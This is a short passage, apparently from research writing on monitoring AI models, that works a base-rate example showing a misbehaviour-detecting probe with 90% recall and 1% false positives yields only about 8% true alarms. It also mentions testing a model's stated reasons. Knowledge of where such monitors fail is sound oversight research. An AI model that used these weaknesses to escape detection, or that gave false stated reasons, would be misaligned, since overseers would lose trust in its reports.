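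False alarms would be a problem even for an accurate probe, because misbehaviour is presumably rare. Suppose that one response in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, and that a probe detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other responses. In 100,000 responses, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Such a probe could still help choose which responses to investigate, for example by editing the prompt to test the stated reasons.
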